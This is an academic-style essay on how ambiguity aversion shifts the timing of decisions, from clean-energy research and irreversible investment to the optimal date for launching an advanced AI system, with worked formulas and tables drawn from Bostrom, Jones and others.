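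The planner can adjust research once the damage event reveals how harmful further warming will be. At ξ = 0.05, research just before the event takes between 4.9 and 6.8 percent of output in the middle 80 percent of cases. Just after it, the range widens to 0.4 to 9.5 percent, because the planner nearly abandons research if damage turns out mild and increases it sharply if damage turns out severe. The median falls slightly, from 5.9 to 5.4 percent, whereas for a neutral planner it rises from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. The difference is probably because the averse planner has prepared for severe damage all along, so learning that damage will be average is fairly good news.

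### Why extreme aversion reduces research

To isolate the two effects, Barnett and colleagues removed the damage event, kept a single known damage curve, and let the planner doubt only the discovery. They then tried much smaller values of ξ.

| Penalty ξ | Research spending |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (neutral) | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.51% |
| 0.05 | 2.83% |
| 0.01 | 2.88% |
| 0.009 | 2.43% |
| 0.008 | 2.00% |
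| 0.007 | 1.55% |

Spending rises almost fourfold and then falls by nearly half. The paper gives no values between 0.05 and 0.01, so the true peak could be higher than 2.88 percent.

The reversal follows from their formula for the value of bringing the discovery nearer. Let G be the gain in the planner's value when the discovery happens. The opponent multiplies the chance of discovery by exp(−G/ξ), which is the first effect. The formula multiplies this by a payoff of ξ(exp(G/ξ) − 1), which is always larger than G and grows with it. The product is

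ξ(1 − exp(−G/ξ))

For a neutral planner this is just G. For an averse planner it is smaller than G, and it can never exceed ξ, however valuable the discovery. Some invented gains show what happens:

| Penalty ξ | Gain from discovery, G | Factor applied to the chance | Value of bringing it nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
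| 0.01 | 0.20 | Almost 0 | 0.010 |

At first, the gain grows fast enough to make up for the falling chance. In the last row, the gain is nearly seven times the neutral planner's, but the planner gives the discovery almost no chance, and the ceiling of 0.01 takes over. In the actual model, research also affects future investment and the planner's position when the discovery arrives. These effects delay the turn but don't prevent it.

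Robust-control preferences imply that the planner likes to learn things early, and a discovery settles a lot at once. Barnett and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the increase in research, because the planner has the same preference at ξ = 0.007, where research falls.

The curve starts to fall at a relative risk aversion of around 100, by the same conversion that gives 21 for ξ = 0.05, and few people would defend a value that high for climate policy. But the formula depends on the ratio G/ξ, so if a technology had stakes ten times as large, the curve would start to fall at a penalty ξ ten times as large, which means less aversion. An amount of aversion that encourages clean-energy research could therefore discourage research into a technology with much higher stakes.

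### Choosing a date when acting settles the matter

Barnett and colleagues' planner can speed up the discovery but does not choose its date. Economists treat the choice of a date as an option, a right to take a step now or later, usually at a cost that cannot be recovered. Ordinary risk makes such an option more valuable, because someone who waits can act after good news and hold back after bad, so more risk usually means a longer wait.

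Ambiguity need not have that effect. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004; journal version 2011) begins with an investor who can pay 145 for a project worth 100 today. In each of the next two periods, the project's value rises or falls by half. The investor values a dollar next period at 20 cents now.

Suppose a rise has a known probability of one half. After one rise the project is worth 150, and investing would bring a profit of 5. Waiting for a second rise would bring a profit of 80 with probability one half, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, and the investor waits. Now suppose the probability might be either one half or one quarter, and the investor judges every choice by the worse of the two. Waiting is then worth only 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, so the investor invests immediately for the profit of 5.

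Ambiguity makes this investor act sooner because it affects only the value of waiting. The project's value is known at the moment of investing, and nothing that happens afterward matters to the investor. Miao and Wang prove more generally that if acting ends the uncertainty, a larger set of possible probabilities lowers the value of waiting without changing the value of acting, so a more ambiguity-averse person never waits longer.

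### Choosing a date when the doubts remain

In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; journal version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki reach the opposite conclusion for a firm that owns a patent and is deciding when to build a factory. Building the factory doesn't remove the firm's uncertainty about the profits it will earn.

This version of their two-period example uses invented numbers and ignores interest. The factory costs 100. If built now, it would earn 45 this year, and next year it would earn 180 in a boom or 20 in a slump. If the firm waits a year, it will build only in a boom, for a profit of 80. Let p be the probability of a boom.

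| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −35 + 160p | 80p |
| p = 0.5 | 45 | 40 |
| p = 0.4 | 29 | 32 |

A firm that is sure p = 0.5 builds now, while a firm that thinks p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each choice by its worst case waits. Pessimism lowers the value of both choices, but it lowers the value of building by twice as much, because a firm that has already built also suffers in a slump. Ambiguity and risk both favor waiting in this example, but for different reasons. More risk raises the value of the patent, while more ambiguity lowers it and lowers the value of the factory even more.

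Nishimura and Ozaki then let profits grow at an uncertain rate in continuous time. The firm uses the lowest growth rate it considers plausible, and builds once yearly profit is high enough. With a discount rate of 5 percent, expected growth of 2 percent, yearly volatility of 20 percent and a factory costing 100, their formulas imply that an ambiguity-neutral firm builds when profit reaches 8.2 a year. A firm whose lowest plausible growth rate is zero waits until profit reaches 9.3.

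An ambiguity-averse firm needs to see a higher current profit before it invests, and an outsider can observe that profit. If the threshold is instead measured by the value the firm itself puts on the factory, it falls from 272 to 186, because a pessimistic firm values every dollar of current profit less. Someone who looked only at that fall would wrongly conclude that ambiguity speeds up the investment.

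Miao and Wang cover both cases with one model. Each period, a number x is drawn at random. In the first version, investing pays x once. In the second, it pays x now and a new random amount in every later period. The investor gives a weight of 1 − ε to the usual distribution of x and a weight of ε to the possibility that the distribution could be anything, which in the worst case means x takes its lowest possible value. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and investing costs 0.5 in the first version and 5 in the second, an ambiguity-neutral investor has the same threshold for investing in both.

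| Distrust ε | Threshold if investing pays once | Threshold if payments continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | Never invests |

A lower threshold means investing sooner. Distrust of 10 percent makes the first investor act only slightly sooner, but it makes the second wait for almost the best possible draw. The second investor waits because investing means committing to an endless series of ambiguous payments, while waiting leaves only the chance of a better draw in doubt. Other costs or discount factors would change the sizes of these effects, but Miao and Wang prove that their directions would stay the same.

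All of these investors use a worst-case rule, like the planner of Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen, so the sizes of some effects may reflect unlimited ambiguity aversion within a narrow set of probabilities. The effects have the same two directions under a milder rule, a robust-control penalty, which Barnett and colleagues use in an appendix. They adapt an options problem from another paper by Miao and Wang, published in 2007. An income stream rises by 0.1 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the investor can pay 10 to receive either the stream itself or its expected present value as a lump sum. The discount rate is 2 percent.

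A neutral investor acts when income reaches 0.62, whether offered the lump sum or the stream. Solving their equations for ξ = 3 gives a threshold of about 0 for the lump sum and 0.74 for the stream. These shifts require very little pessimism, since the opponent changes the average shock by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to detect even in a century of data.

The lump sum resembles the clean-energy discovery because both end the uncertainty and become more attractive, relative to carrying on, as aversion grows. But in this comparison more aversion always moves the investor toward the lump sum, whereas it eventually reduces the planner's research spending. The investor can take the lump sum at any moment, while the planner has to wait for a discovery that may not come and spends less on research when extremely pessimistic about its arrival.

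While they wait, these investors see new values of x or of income, but they never learn which probabilities are right, and the set of probabilities they consider stays the same. If waiting gradually narrowed that set, it would have extra value that these models leave out, and where ambiguity hurries the decision, that effect would be weaker.

### When both waiting and acting are ambiguous

A planner may have doubts about both waiting and acting. Miao and Wang give the example of a firm deciding when to close. Its future revenue is ambiguous if it stays open, and the value of whatever it does next may also be ambiguous if it closes. The firm closes when revenue drops below a threshold, so here a higher threshold means acting sooner.

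In one example, a firm's revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 each period. Its fixed cost is 0.5, its discount factor is 0.9, and its outside value is between 0 and 2, with an average of 1. A neutral firm closes when revenue falls below 0.48. If the firm distrusts the revenue forecast by 20 percent, the threshold rises to 0.52 because staying open looks worse. The same distrust in the outside value alone lowers the threshold to 0.44 because closing looks worse. With both, the threshold is again about 0.48, so the firm behaves almost as a neutral firm does despite being much more pessimistic.

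Miao and Wang conclude that the timing depends on how ambiguous continuing is compared with stopping. Neither the total ambiguity nor the strength of the aversion to it is enough to predict whether stopping comes earlier or later.

Asano (2005), in *Irreversibilities and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers a government that can permanently end emissions of a pollutant by paying a known cost. The harm done by each unit of the pollutant changes unpredictably over time, and the government acts when that harm reaches a threshold. Two irreversibilities have opposite effects on the timing. The government cannot recover the cost of the policy, which is a reason to wait, but the pollutant stays in the air for years, which is a reason to act sooner.

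Robert Pindyck had earlier found that more risk raises the threshold and so delays the policy, but Asano finds that more ambiguity can lower it. This is because the government plans for the worst case, in which harm grows quickly, and adopting the policy today prevents future emissions from adding to that harm. For example, with a discount rate of 5 percent, a yearly volatility of harm of 10 percent, and a pollutant decay rate of 0.5 percent, Asano's formula gives a threshold 27 percent lower when the government plans for harm to grow by 2 percent a year instead of the 1 percent it expects.

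The pollutant already in the air keeps doing uncertain harm after the government acts, so acting reduces the government's exposure to ambiguity but doesn't end it. Because the policy's cost is known, that reduction is enough to justify acting earlier. If the cost were also ambiguous, the government would be like the firm that is unsure of both its revenue and its outside value, and the policy could come later.

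### Remedies that might do harm

The clean-energy discovery may come late, but once it comes, it works and has no side effects. A launch may fail, so the research results above do not carry over to it directly.

Solar geoengineering is a climate remedy with some of the same danger. It would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but it might disrupt rainfall that many people depend on. For a small change in its use, the direction test works as it did for abatement, with side effects replacing cost. An ambiguity-averse planner might prefer abatement, which also reduces warming but has better-known drawbacks. However, a government could start geoengineering on a small scale and phase it out if it went badly (stopping abruptly would bring the suppressed warming back fast). This makes it an easier problem than a launch that nobody can reverse.

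The formula for the value of bringing a discovery nearer shows how much the possibility of failure matters. Suppose that the event succeeds with probability 0.9, for a gain of 0.1, and fails with probability 0.1, for a loss of 0.5. A neutral planner values it at 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 and would pay to hasten it. In robust control the opponent distorts the two chances separately. At ξ = 0.4, the value becomes

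0.9 × 0.4 × (1 − exp(−0.1/0.4)) + 0.1 × 0.4 × (1 − exp(0.5/0.4)) = 0.080 − 0.100 = −0.02

and the planner would pay to delay it.

In this formula, a gain can never count for more than ξ, but there is no limit on how much a loss can count. Let p be the probability of failure and L the loss. Once L exceeds ξ × log(1/p), the value is negative however large the gain, so the planner would not choose to hasten the event. With p = 0.1 and ξ = 0.4, this threshold is a loss of 0.92.

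However, the loss L is the difference in value between the planner's present situation and failure, and aversion also lowers the value of the present situation. A planner who expects some other disaster while waiting therefore has less to lose from a failed launch than one who feels safe.

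## Writing the launch decision as a model

We can calculate a launch date from this trade-off using today's launch risk p₀, the background hazard λ, and the safety progress rate g. The problem then has the same form as the climate problems, with the launch date T replacing abatement and the chance of survival replacing expected utility. Each set of values for p₀, λ, and g is a candidate model.

### The best date for survival

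Suppose the planner cares only about whether civilization survives. It gets through T years of waiting with probability exp(−λT), and by then launch risk has fallen to p₀exp(−gT). If a successful launch ends the background hazard for good, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

S(T) = exp(−λT) × (1 − p₀ exp(−gT))

Write p for the launch risk at date T. As T increases, the logarithm of S changes at the rate −λ + gp/(1 − p). The first term is the survival lost by waiting, and the second is the gain from a safer launch. The gain shrinks as p falls, so S has a single peak, where the two are equal:

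p/(1 − p) = λ/g, which means p = λ/(λ + g)

The planner should launch when launch risk has fallen to that level, after a delay of

T = (1/g) × log(p₀(λ + g)/λ)

If launch risk is already at or below λ/(λ + g), the best date is now.

With λ = 1%, g = 10% and p₀ = 50%, the planner launches after 17 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 9.1 percent. The chance of survival is then 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch. Survival changes little with the exact date, at 74 percent for a launch after 10 years and 75 percent after 25. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the planner waits 39 years, until the launch risk has fallen to 1 percent.

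A higher launch risk today always means a later launch, and a higher background hazard an earlier one. Faster safety progress can do either. Keeping λ at 1 percent and p₀ at 50 percent:

| Safety progress rate g | Launch risk at the best date | Delay | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None | 50% |
| 3% | 25% | 23 years | 60% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 17 years | 77% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 6 years | 92% |

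Waiting achieves too little to justify the exposure when progress is very slow, while very fast progress soon gives the planner most of the available gains.

Bostrom cites an earlier model of this kind by Binder (2021), in which the planner launches when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here must mean the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, which grows at the proportional rate gp/(1 − p), so the rule is the same as the one above. This differs from g = λ, since g is still ten times λ on the launch date in the main example. Binder's version is more general because it doesn't require launch risk to fall at a constant rate. Binder also points out that λ depends on whose survival counts. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of 9.1 percent, 22 years before a planner who counts only a 0.1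 percent yearly threat to humanity.

Oddly, a planner with the survival objective launches immediately even at a 99 percent risk if there is no safety progress. A constant hazard eventually destroys civilization, so a 1 percent chance of escape is better than none, and the objective places no value on the years people would have lived in the meantime.

### Counting life-years

Bostrom's planner does count those years, and maximizes the expected remaining life-years of people now alive. This person-affecting objective gives no weight to people who might exist later. Before the launch, each person's yearly chance of death, m₀, is 2.5 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. After a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This rate, m₁, is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

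If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives more expected life-years whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so the break-even launch risk is 97 percent. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misread as the risk at which this planner would choose to launch. A planner who can wait holds out for a much lower risk. Expected life-years with a launch at date T are

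E(T) = (1 − exp(−m₀T))/m₀ + exp(−m₀T) × (1 − p)/m₁

where the first term covers the years before the launch. The best date comes when launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g). This is nearly the survival rule with m₀ in place of λ, and the small correction m₁ appears because life before the launch has some value. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner launches at about 19 percent. The best delays are:

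| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

These are Bostrom's figures except for the 31.4 years, which follows from his formula. His table has 14.3 there, apparently copied from the neighboring column for a starting risk of 80 percent. With the correction, his finding that very fast and very slow progress both favor an earlier launch is even clearer.

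He then refines the objective in steps. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the basic delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future life-years at 3 percent a year lengthens the delay to 11.3 years, since much of the benefit lies centuries away. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay drops to 6.7 years. Finally, if each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the delay rises to 8.4 years.

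Making the prize still larger has a limited effect. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the planner would wait as long as launch risk was above 34 percent. The survival rule gives the same threshold if we set λ to 5.5 percent, the sum of the death rate and the discount rate, because with a prize that large only the chance of reaching it matters.

Häggström finds the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasized the far future. Bostrom notes that from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts possible future people, even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk, but he leaves that analysis for later work.

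### A short pause once the technology exists

So far the planner could launch at any time. Bostrom also considers a version with two phases. In the first, nobody can build the system yet, and safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but the planner holds it back. Researchers can now study the system itself and use it in their work, so launch risk falls quickly at first, by 70 percent a year. The annual decline then slows to 25 percent, later to 5 or 10 percent, and finally to 2 percent.

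In most of his scenarios the best policy is a pause of some months or a few years at the start of the second phase. The reason is that the acceptable launch risk rises as progress slows. With 3 percent discounting and a doubled quality of life, his formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 2% | 53% |

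A planner facing a launch risk of 15 percent would therefore wait through the two fast stages and launch by the time progress slowed to 5 percent a year.

If the planner can also speed up the first phase, doing so is often worthwhile because the fast progress starts sooner. In one case where the system would have taken five years to build, the best plan launches it after 1.3 years. A more dangerous world also favors moving faster. If weaker AI systems doubled the death rate during the pause, for example by spreading the means to make biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter.

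The case for pausing late depends on when the danger arises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of equal length at different points in development. A late pause can make safety research more productive because stronger models are available, and the knowledge gained has less time to become outdated. But a late pause can't prevent the dangerous steps that developers have already taken, and the yearly hazard may have risen by then. Bostrom's model leaves out the danger of those earlier steps because it places all the launch risk on a single date.

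### Seven possible risk levels

In Bostrom's most elaborate version, the planner does not know the launch risk. When the system first exists, the risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner gives each value the same weight. Safety work then reduces the true risk. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current launch risk. After each test, the planner updates the weights by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or wait.

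These are seven candidate models with explicit weights, so this would be a natural place for ambiguity aversion. It does not enter. According to the technical appendix, the value of launching at date T is

Σ qₘ U(T | pₘ)

where qₘ is the current weight on risk level m, pₘ is that level's launch risk at date T, and U is expected utility. This is a plain weighted average, the ambiguity-neutral case of the smooth model. The planner is averse to risk, since extra years of life have diminishing value, but that aversion applies equally to known probabilities.

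Without tests, the planner chooses the same pause as one who knows that the risk is 50 percent. Expected utility is linear in launch risk, so only the average of the seven levels matters, and that average is exactly 50 percent. An ambiguity-averse planner might choose a different pause, because a concave φ would give extra weight to the levels at which a launch is most likely to fail.

Test results change the policy because they move the average. By the first test, safety work has lowered it from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers it to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64. The planner therefore launches early after good results and late after bad ones, which is a form of recourse. Bostrom finds that testing raises expected utility, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch.

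All seven levels share the same death rate and schedule of safety progress. Uncertainty about either would matter even to a neutral planner. If the hazard λ in the survival model is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, instead of 1 percent for certain, the best delay rises from 17 to 19 years, because the longer civilization lasts, the more likely it is that λ is zero.

### Counting consumption

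Economists more often measure the benefits of AI in consumption, which makes the launch decision depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who can run an advanced AI for as long as seems worthwhile. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the extinction risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption.

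How long the value of life, in these units, takes to rise from six to ten depends on relative risk aversion, which also measures the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, where relative risk aversion is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold. The planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is five, which the value of life already exceeds, so the planner never turns the AI on.

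Jones's second model is closer to a launch. The extinction risk comes all at once, and the planner either accepts it or does without the AI, in which case consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Relative risk aversion | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Consumption grows 10% a year and mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
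| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When relative risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling. People in rich countries are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption can add only a little. Longer lives are not subject to that ceiling because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as existential risk. Bostrom's break-even risk is so high because nearly all of the gain he counts is extra years of life.

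Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question for an AI that takes over economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With a 3 percent discount rate, their planner tolerates an immediate extinction risk of 45 percent under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28 percent at a relative risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at 2. (Their text gives the middle figure once as 0.0028 percent, but their table has 0.28.)

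Much of that collapse seems to come from the scale of the utility function. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. That figure looks like yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. The scale hardly matters with logarithmic utility, but at higher risk aversion it makes a year of life very valuable relative to consumption. The last column below shows the tolerated risk recalculated with Jones's value of six.

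| Relative risk aversion | Tolerated risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Curvature still matters a lot, since the tolerated risk falls about sevenfold in the last column. But a planner who tolerates only one chance in 100,000 does so mainly because of where the scale starts.

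### How the objective changes the date

Jones and Growiec and Prettner calculate whether to accept a given risk, not when. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, but leaves this out of the model. We can add it by rearranging Bostrom's formula. The planner should launch when launch risk has fallen to

k × h/(h + g)

Here k is the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice, and h is the hazard plus the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which the future loses weight while the planner waits. For the survival objective, k is 1 and h is λ. For life-years without discounting, k is 97 percent and h is 2.5 percent. A planner with a very high break-even risk can therefore still wait for a fairly low launch risk if safety progress is fast compared with h.

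In Jones's second model the formula is only approximate, because the economy keeps growing during the wait and the gain from AI shrinks as people get richer. The table below allows for that growth. In every row, launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| What the planner maximizes | Launch risk at the best date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people now alive | 19% | 9 years |
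| Survival, with a background hazard of 1% | 9.1% | 17 years |
| Survival, with a background hazard of 0.1% | 1.0% | 39 years |
| Consumption, logarithmic utility | 5.9% | 21 years |
| Consumption, relative risk aversion of 2 | 0.7% | 43 years |
| The same, if AI also halves mortality | 5.0% | 23 years |
| Consumption, relative risk aversion of 3 | 0.07% | 66 years |

These planners agree on how dangerous the launch is and how fast it is becoming safer, yet they would wait anywhere from 9 to 66 years. Part of the spread comes from what each one counts as a loss from waiting. The life-years planner loses 2.5 percent of the present population every year. Jones's model has no background risk of extinction, and births replace the people who die, so the loss from waiting comes mostly from discounting the future.

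The launch date also depends on how large the benefits of a launch would be. If the launch halves mortality, it comes 20 years earlier at a relative risk aversion of 2, even though launch risk and the pace of safety work are unchanged. Two planners may therefore agree on the probabilities and still choose dates decades apart, so measuring the effect of ambiguity aversion requires holding the objective fixed.

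## Testing which way ambiguity aversion moves the launch date

To isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion, we can keep survival as the only objective and give the planner two equally weighted models that differ in one parameter. The direction test from the abatement problem then applies, with the launch date T in place of abatement and the chance of survival S(T) in place of expected utility. Aversion delays the launch if, at the date an ambiguity-neutral planner would choose, another year of waiting helps more in the model with the lower chance of survival, and brings the launch forward if another year helps less there.

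The dates below are an original illustration with invented parameter values. Launch risk today is 50 percent, the background hazard is 1 percent a year, and safety progress is 10 percent a year, except where the table gives two values. The planner picks one date and keeps it. The averse planner uses φ(v) = −exp(−10v), where v is the chance of survival, so a model in which survival is ten percentage points lower gets 2.7 times the weight. The last column shows unlimited aversion, where only the worst model counts.

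| Ambiguous quantity | Two possible values | Neutral planner | Averse planner | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch risk today | 20% or 80% | 17.0 years | 19.0 years | 21.7 years |
| Background hazard | 0.2% or 5% | 11.1 years | 5.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Safety progress rate | 2% or 20% | 12.7 years | 18.1 years | 20.3 years |
| Safety progress rate | 0.5% or 20% | 10.5 years | 4.1 years | Immediately |

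Strictly, the test requires expected utility to be concave in the action, and S(T) is not concave at very late dates. But each planner's objective here has a single peak, so the test still gives the right direction.

### Doubt about launch risk

Ambiguity about launch risk has much the same effect as ambiguity about climate damage. At the neutral planner's launch date of 17 years, the chance of survival is 81 percent if launch risk started at 20 percent and 72 percent if it started at 80 percent. Waiting another year lowers survival by half a percentage point in the safer model, where little launch risk remains, and raises it by half a point in the more dangerous one. An ambiguity-averse planner gives more weight to the more dangerous model, where survival is lower and waiting helps, and so launches later.

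The averse planner puts 68 percent of the weight on the dangerous model and acts as if today's launch risk were 61 percent instead of 50. It still waits until the estimated risk has fallen to 9.1 percent, which takes two years longer from the higher starting estimate. Even unlimited aversion adds only 4.7 years, the time launch risk takes to fall from 80 to 50 percent at this rate of progress.

### Doubt about the background hazard

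When the background hazard is ambiguous, aversion moves the launch earlier rather than later. At the neutral planner's launch date of 11.1 years, the chance of survival is 82 percent with the low hazard and 48 percent with the high one. Waiting another year raises that chance by 1.5 points in the low-hazard model, where there is still time to make the launch safer, and lowers it by 1.5 points in the high-hazard model. The averse planner therefore launches in half the time and accepts a launch risk of 29 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for the neutral planner. The shift is larger than when launch risk is ambiguous, mainly because the two models' survival chances differ by 34 points at the neutral date instead of 9.

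Doubt about the hazard and aversion to that doubt move the launch date in opposite directions. A planner who knew that the hazard was 2.6 percent, the average of the two values, would launch after 8.9 years. As in the previous section, doubt makes even a neutral planner wait longer, here until 11.1 years. An averse planner with the same beliefs would launch after 5.5 years. Predicting how a planner will respond to uncertainty about the hazard therefore requires knowing their attitude to it as well as their beliefs.

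A hazard of 5 percent a year is very high for threats to civilization as a whole. If both hazard values are a tenth as large, at 0.02 and 0.5 percent, the neutral planner waits 30.5 years, the averse planner 26.4, and the worst-case planner 23.5. Ambiguity aversion still shortens the wait, but by a smaller proportion.

### Doubt about safety progress

Slow safety progress lowers the chance of survival at any given date, so the ambiguity-averse planner always gives more weight to the model with slow progress. This can delay the launch or bring it forward, because slow progress may be a reason to wait longer or to stop waiting.

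If the slow rate is 2 percent, the ambiguity-averse planner waits about five years beyond the neutral date of 12.7 years. Launch risk in the slow model is still 39 percent at the neutral date, and waiting another year reduces it enough to outweigh the background hazard. If the slow rate is 0.5 percent, waiting another year removes less danger than it adds, so a planner who considers only that model launches at once.

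With a fast rate of 20 percent, the effect of aversion on the launch date changes direction when the slow rate is about 1.3 percent. The best date for the fast model alone is 11.8 years, and the slow model's best date is later than that if its rate is above 1.3 percent and earlier if its rate is below. The direction also depends on the fast rate. If the two possible rates were 2 and 5 percent, the slow model would have the earlier best date, 20.3 years against 22.0, and aversion would bring the launch slightly forward.

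A planner who follows a pure worst-case rule launches immediately, which gives a 50 percent chance of survival in both models. Compared with launching after 10.5 years, this raises the chance of survival by less than 3 percentage points if progress is slow and lowers it by about 35 if progress is fast. Few people would accept that trade if they thought the two models equally likely. The planner with finite ambiguity aversion also rejects it and waits 4.1 years.

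The reversal also depends on the survival objective, which places no value on the years people live before a launch. Under the general launch rule from the previous section, a planner whose break-even risk is below today's launch risk waits longer when safety progress is slower, no matter how slow it is. Ambiguity about safety progress therefore always favors waiting for such a planner. One example is Jones's planner with a relative risk aversion of 2, who would accept a risk of at most about 5 percent.

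### Why the direction changes

A slightly averse planner prefers whatever narrows the gap in survival between the models, and waiting affects that gap differently for each parameter.

With ambiguous launch risk, the models are 60 points apart if the planner launches today. Safety work shrinks the gap every year, to 9 points by year 17. With an ambiguous background hazard, there is no gap if the planner launches today, because the hazard has had no time to act. If the planner waits, the gap widens for decades.

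With ambiguous safety progress, the gap also starts at zero, but it rises and then falls. For rates of 2 and 20 percent, it peaks at 31 points after 10.8 years. The neutral planner launches after this peak, so waiting past the neutral date narrows the gap. For rates of 0.5 and 20 percent, the gap peaks after 13.5 years, which is later than the neutral date, so waiting past that date widens the gap until the peak.

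In the climate problem, the most important ambiguities are about what happens if the planner does too little, so abatement usually narrows the gap. A launch planner faces ambiguous danger from both launching and waiting. Waiting resembles abatement when the planner is unsure about the launch risk, but launching resembles it when the planner is unsure about the background hazard. The direction test therefore carries over from climate economics, but we can't assume that waiting is the cautious choice just because cutting emissions is.

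### Diagnosis and treatment

Bostrom compares the launch to heart surgery, and health economists have found the same reversal in medical decisions. In *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) show that ambiguity aversion makes a decision-maker more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, but less inclined when the effect of the treatment is ambiguous.

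Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a healthy patient has a utility of 100 without treatment and 90 with it, because of side effects, while a sick patient has 30 without treatment and 70 with it. The chance that the patient is sick is either 10 or 30 percent, with equal weights. Expected utility is:

| | 10% chance of illness | 30% chance of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 93 | 79 | 86 |
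| Treatment | 88 | 84 | 86 |

A neutral doctor is indifferent, but an averse one treats, because treatment works like insurance against the more worrying diagnosis.

Now suppose the patient is certainly sick and has a utility of 60 without treatment. Treatment raises this to 80 if it succeeds and lowers it to 0 if it fails, and the chance of failure is either 10 or 40 percent. Treating gives an expected utility of 72 or 48, which again averages to 60, the same as not treating. This time the averse doctor declines, because only treatment exposes the patient to the ambiguity.

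The background hazard corresponds to the disease, and launch risk to the danger of the operation. In the medical model, doubt about the disease favors operating and doubt about the operation favors waiting, which matches the launch dates. This supports the reasoning but is not independent evidence about AI, since the medical model uses the same smooth ambiguity preferences.

A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat, and *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) adds that option. When treatment itself is ambiguous, a test that predicts treatment failure narrows the spread of expected utility. In the example above, using a test that is right 90 percent of the time and treating only after a good result gives an expected utility of 75.6 or 68.4. These values are 7.2 points apart, compared with 24 for treating directly.

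An ambiguity-averse doctor who would otherwise treat at once is therefore more likely to test first. But one who is undecided between testing and not treating becomes more inclined not to treat, since that avoids the ambiguity entirely. Aversion shifts the range of beliefs in which testing is best, and Sevim and Felder find that the range can widen or narrow. By the same reasoning, an averse launch planner might value safety tests more than a neutral planner would if the alternative is to launch now, and less if it is to keep waiting.

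They also consider people who dislike not knowing what a test will show. These people test less, both when the diagnosis is ambiguous and when the treatment is. Modeling this attitude requires extending the smooth model, and the attitude seems a poor guide for a planner who can act on the result.

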